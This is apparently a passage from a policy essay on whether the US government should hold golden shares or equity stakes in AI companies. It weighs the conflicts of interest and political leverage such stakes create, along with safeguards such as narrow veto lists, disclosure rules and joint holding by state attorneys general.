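R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses "golden share" for a partial stake like the one OpenAI offered, but owning shares is different from holding a veto. When the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it gained a claim on the company's value but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it has a veto but no claim on profits. The Cato Institute, a think tank, estimates that the administration has various kinds of interests in about 20 companies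 (cited in Fortune, 2026).

A government that starts with a passive stake may later use it to influence the company. According to R Street, France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to temporarily raise its holding in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. The extra votes let it defeat a resolution that would have denied double votes to long-term shareholders such as itself.

The case for public ownership is that AI may make a few people enormously rich, and shares would give everyone else part of the gain. But shares would also give the government a reason to avoid costly safety measures, as the OpenAI Foundation's stake does for its directors. A 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the stake would give the government a vested interest in decisions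 about limiting releases.

The government already gains from corporate profits through taxes, so this financial motive isn't entirely new. A stake makes it more immediate, because officials can watch the share price fall on the day they intervene. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) quotes Trump, pleased with the Intel deal, saying he "should be a stockbroker."

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's large holdings in oil companies have made its government more reluctant to act on climate change. It recommends using separate means to share AI's wealth and to control AI companies. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America Incorporated* (2025) proposes a dedicated fund in which professionals manage the government's stakes. That might reduce favoritism toward particular companies, but the managers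 would still want share prices to rise.

### What the government might want for its consent

A golden share without a claim on profits avoids that conflict but not the political ones. Suppose Anthropic needs the government's consent to merge with another company. The Pentagon, a customer, wants contract terms that Anthropic has refused, as happened in early 2026. Officials could hold up the merger until Anthropic accepted terms that no law required, and the public might never learn that the merger and the contract were connected.

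Bargains of this kind are plausible because the U.S. Steel share was a condition of an approval. Companies may also offer something before anyone asks. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's offer of a stake became public six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A speaker in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* wondered whether Altman wanted not only to share AI's gains but also to befriend Trump or win government contracts. The timing of the offer doesn't prove either motive.

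The holder might also favor the party in office. Even if the government never uses its veto, a company that expects to need consent next year has a reason to please the president now, perhaps by softening its model's answers about the president. The next president could want the opposite, which would make the company's behavior depend on elections in a way its users couldn't see.

A golden share would also give foreign customers reason for concern. Supporters of a ban on TikTok often cited the Chinese state's share in a ByteDance subsidiary, although TikTok denied that the share gave Beijing any power over the international app. According to Techdirt, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges. A European hospital or ministry could be just as suspicious of an AI company in which the US president held a golden share.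 Foreigners already know that Washington can issue orders to American companies, but a share in a president's own name would make that influence look more personal.

### Would safeguards prevent abuse?

A narrow list of vetoes is the most useful safeguard, because a holder with fewer vetoes has fewer favors to trade. Granite City shows that a narrow list isn't enough. The charter should also let the company get a quick court ruling on whether a decision is on the list, and set a deadline for the holder to decide. If the holder misses the deadline, the company could go ahead with anything it can later reverse. Handing over a model's weights should still need the holder's express consent, because nobody can reliably get them back.

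Requiring the holder of a golden share to publish its reasons would discourage it from refusing a merger over an unrelated contract. But an official who can get the same result with a phone call doesn't have to issue a refusal, so there would be no reasons to publish. The public heard about the threat to U.S. Steel mainly because the White House was proud of it. A better rule would require the company to disclose every contact with the government about a listed decision, with a delay for genuine military secrets.

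Judges can help only if somebody sues. U.S. Steel chose not to fight, and an AI company with federal contracts might do the same. Giving the trustees their own right to sue could help, since they would have less to fear from losing a contract. Even then, judges tend to defer to the government when it cites national security, so the law creating the share should require them to apply a test like Europe's.

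An expiry date stops a veto from outliving its purpose, but a company can wait for the date to pass. Nobody knows when AI will be most dangerous, so a fixed expiry date could come at a bad time. The veto could instead lapse every five years unless legislators renewed it, which would force them to review how the holder had used it.

Choosing who in government would hold the share is harder. Treasury and Commerce answer to the president, and an independent agency may offer little more protection from presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress probably can't hold the veto itself. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let a board of nine members of Congress veto decisions by the authority running Washington's airports.

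A private foundation could hold the golden share instead of the government. The search engine Ecosia gave a small share to the Purpose Foundation in 2018 so that the foundation could block a sale of the company. This keeps politicians out, but it adds another unelected overseer.

State attorneys general are the best candidates to hold the golden share, because voters elect most of them and the president can't dismiss them. Three states could hold it jointly, with two votes needed to block a decision. If they voted independently and each had a 10% chance of opposing a harmless decision for political reasons, the chance of wrongly blocking it would fall to about 3%. If each had an 80% chance of opposing a harmful decision, the chance of blocking it would rise to about 90%. The improvement would be smaller if all three states depended on the same companies for jobs and tax revenue, so at least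 one should be a state where AI companies employ few people.
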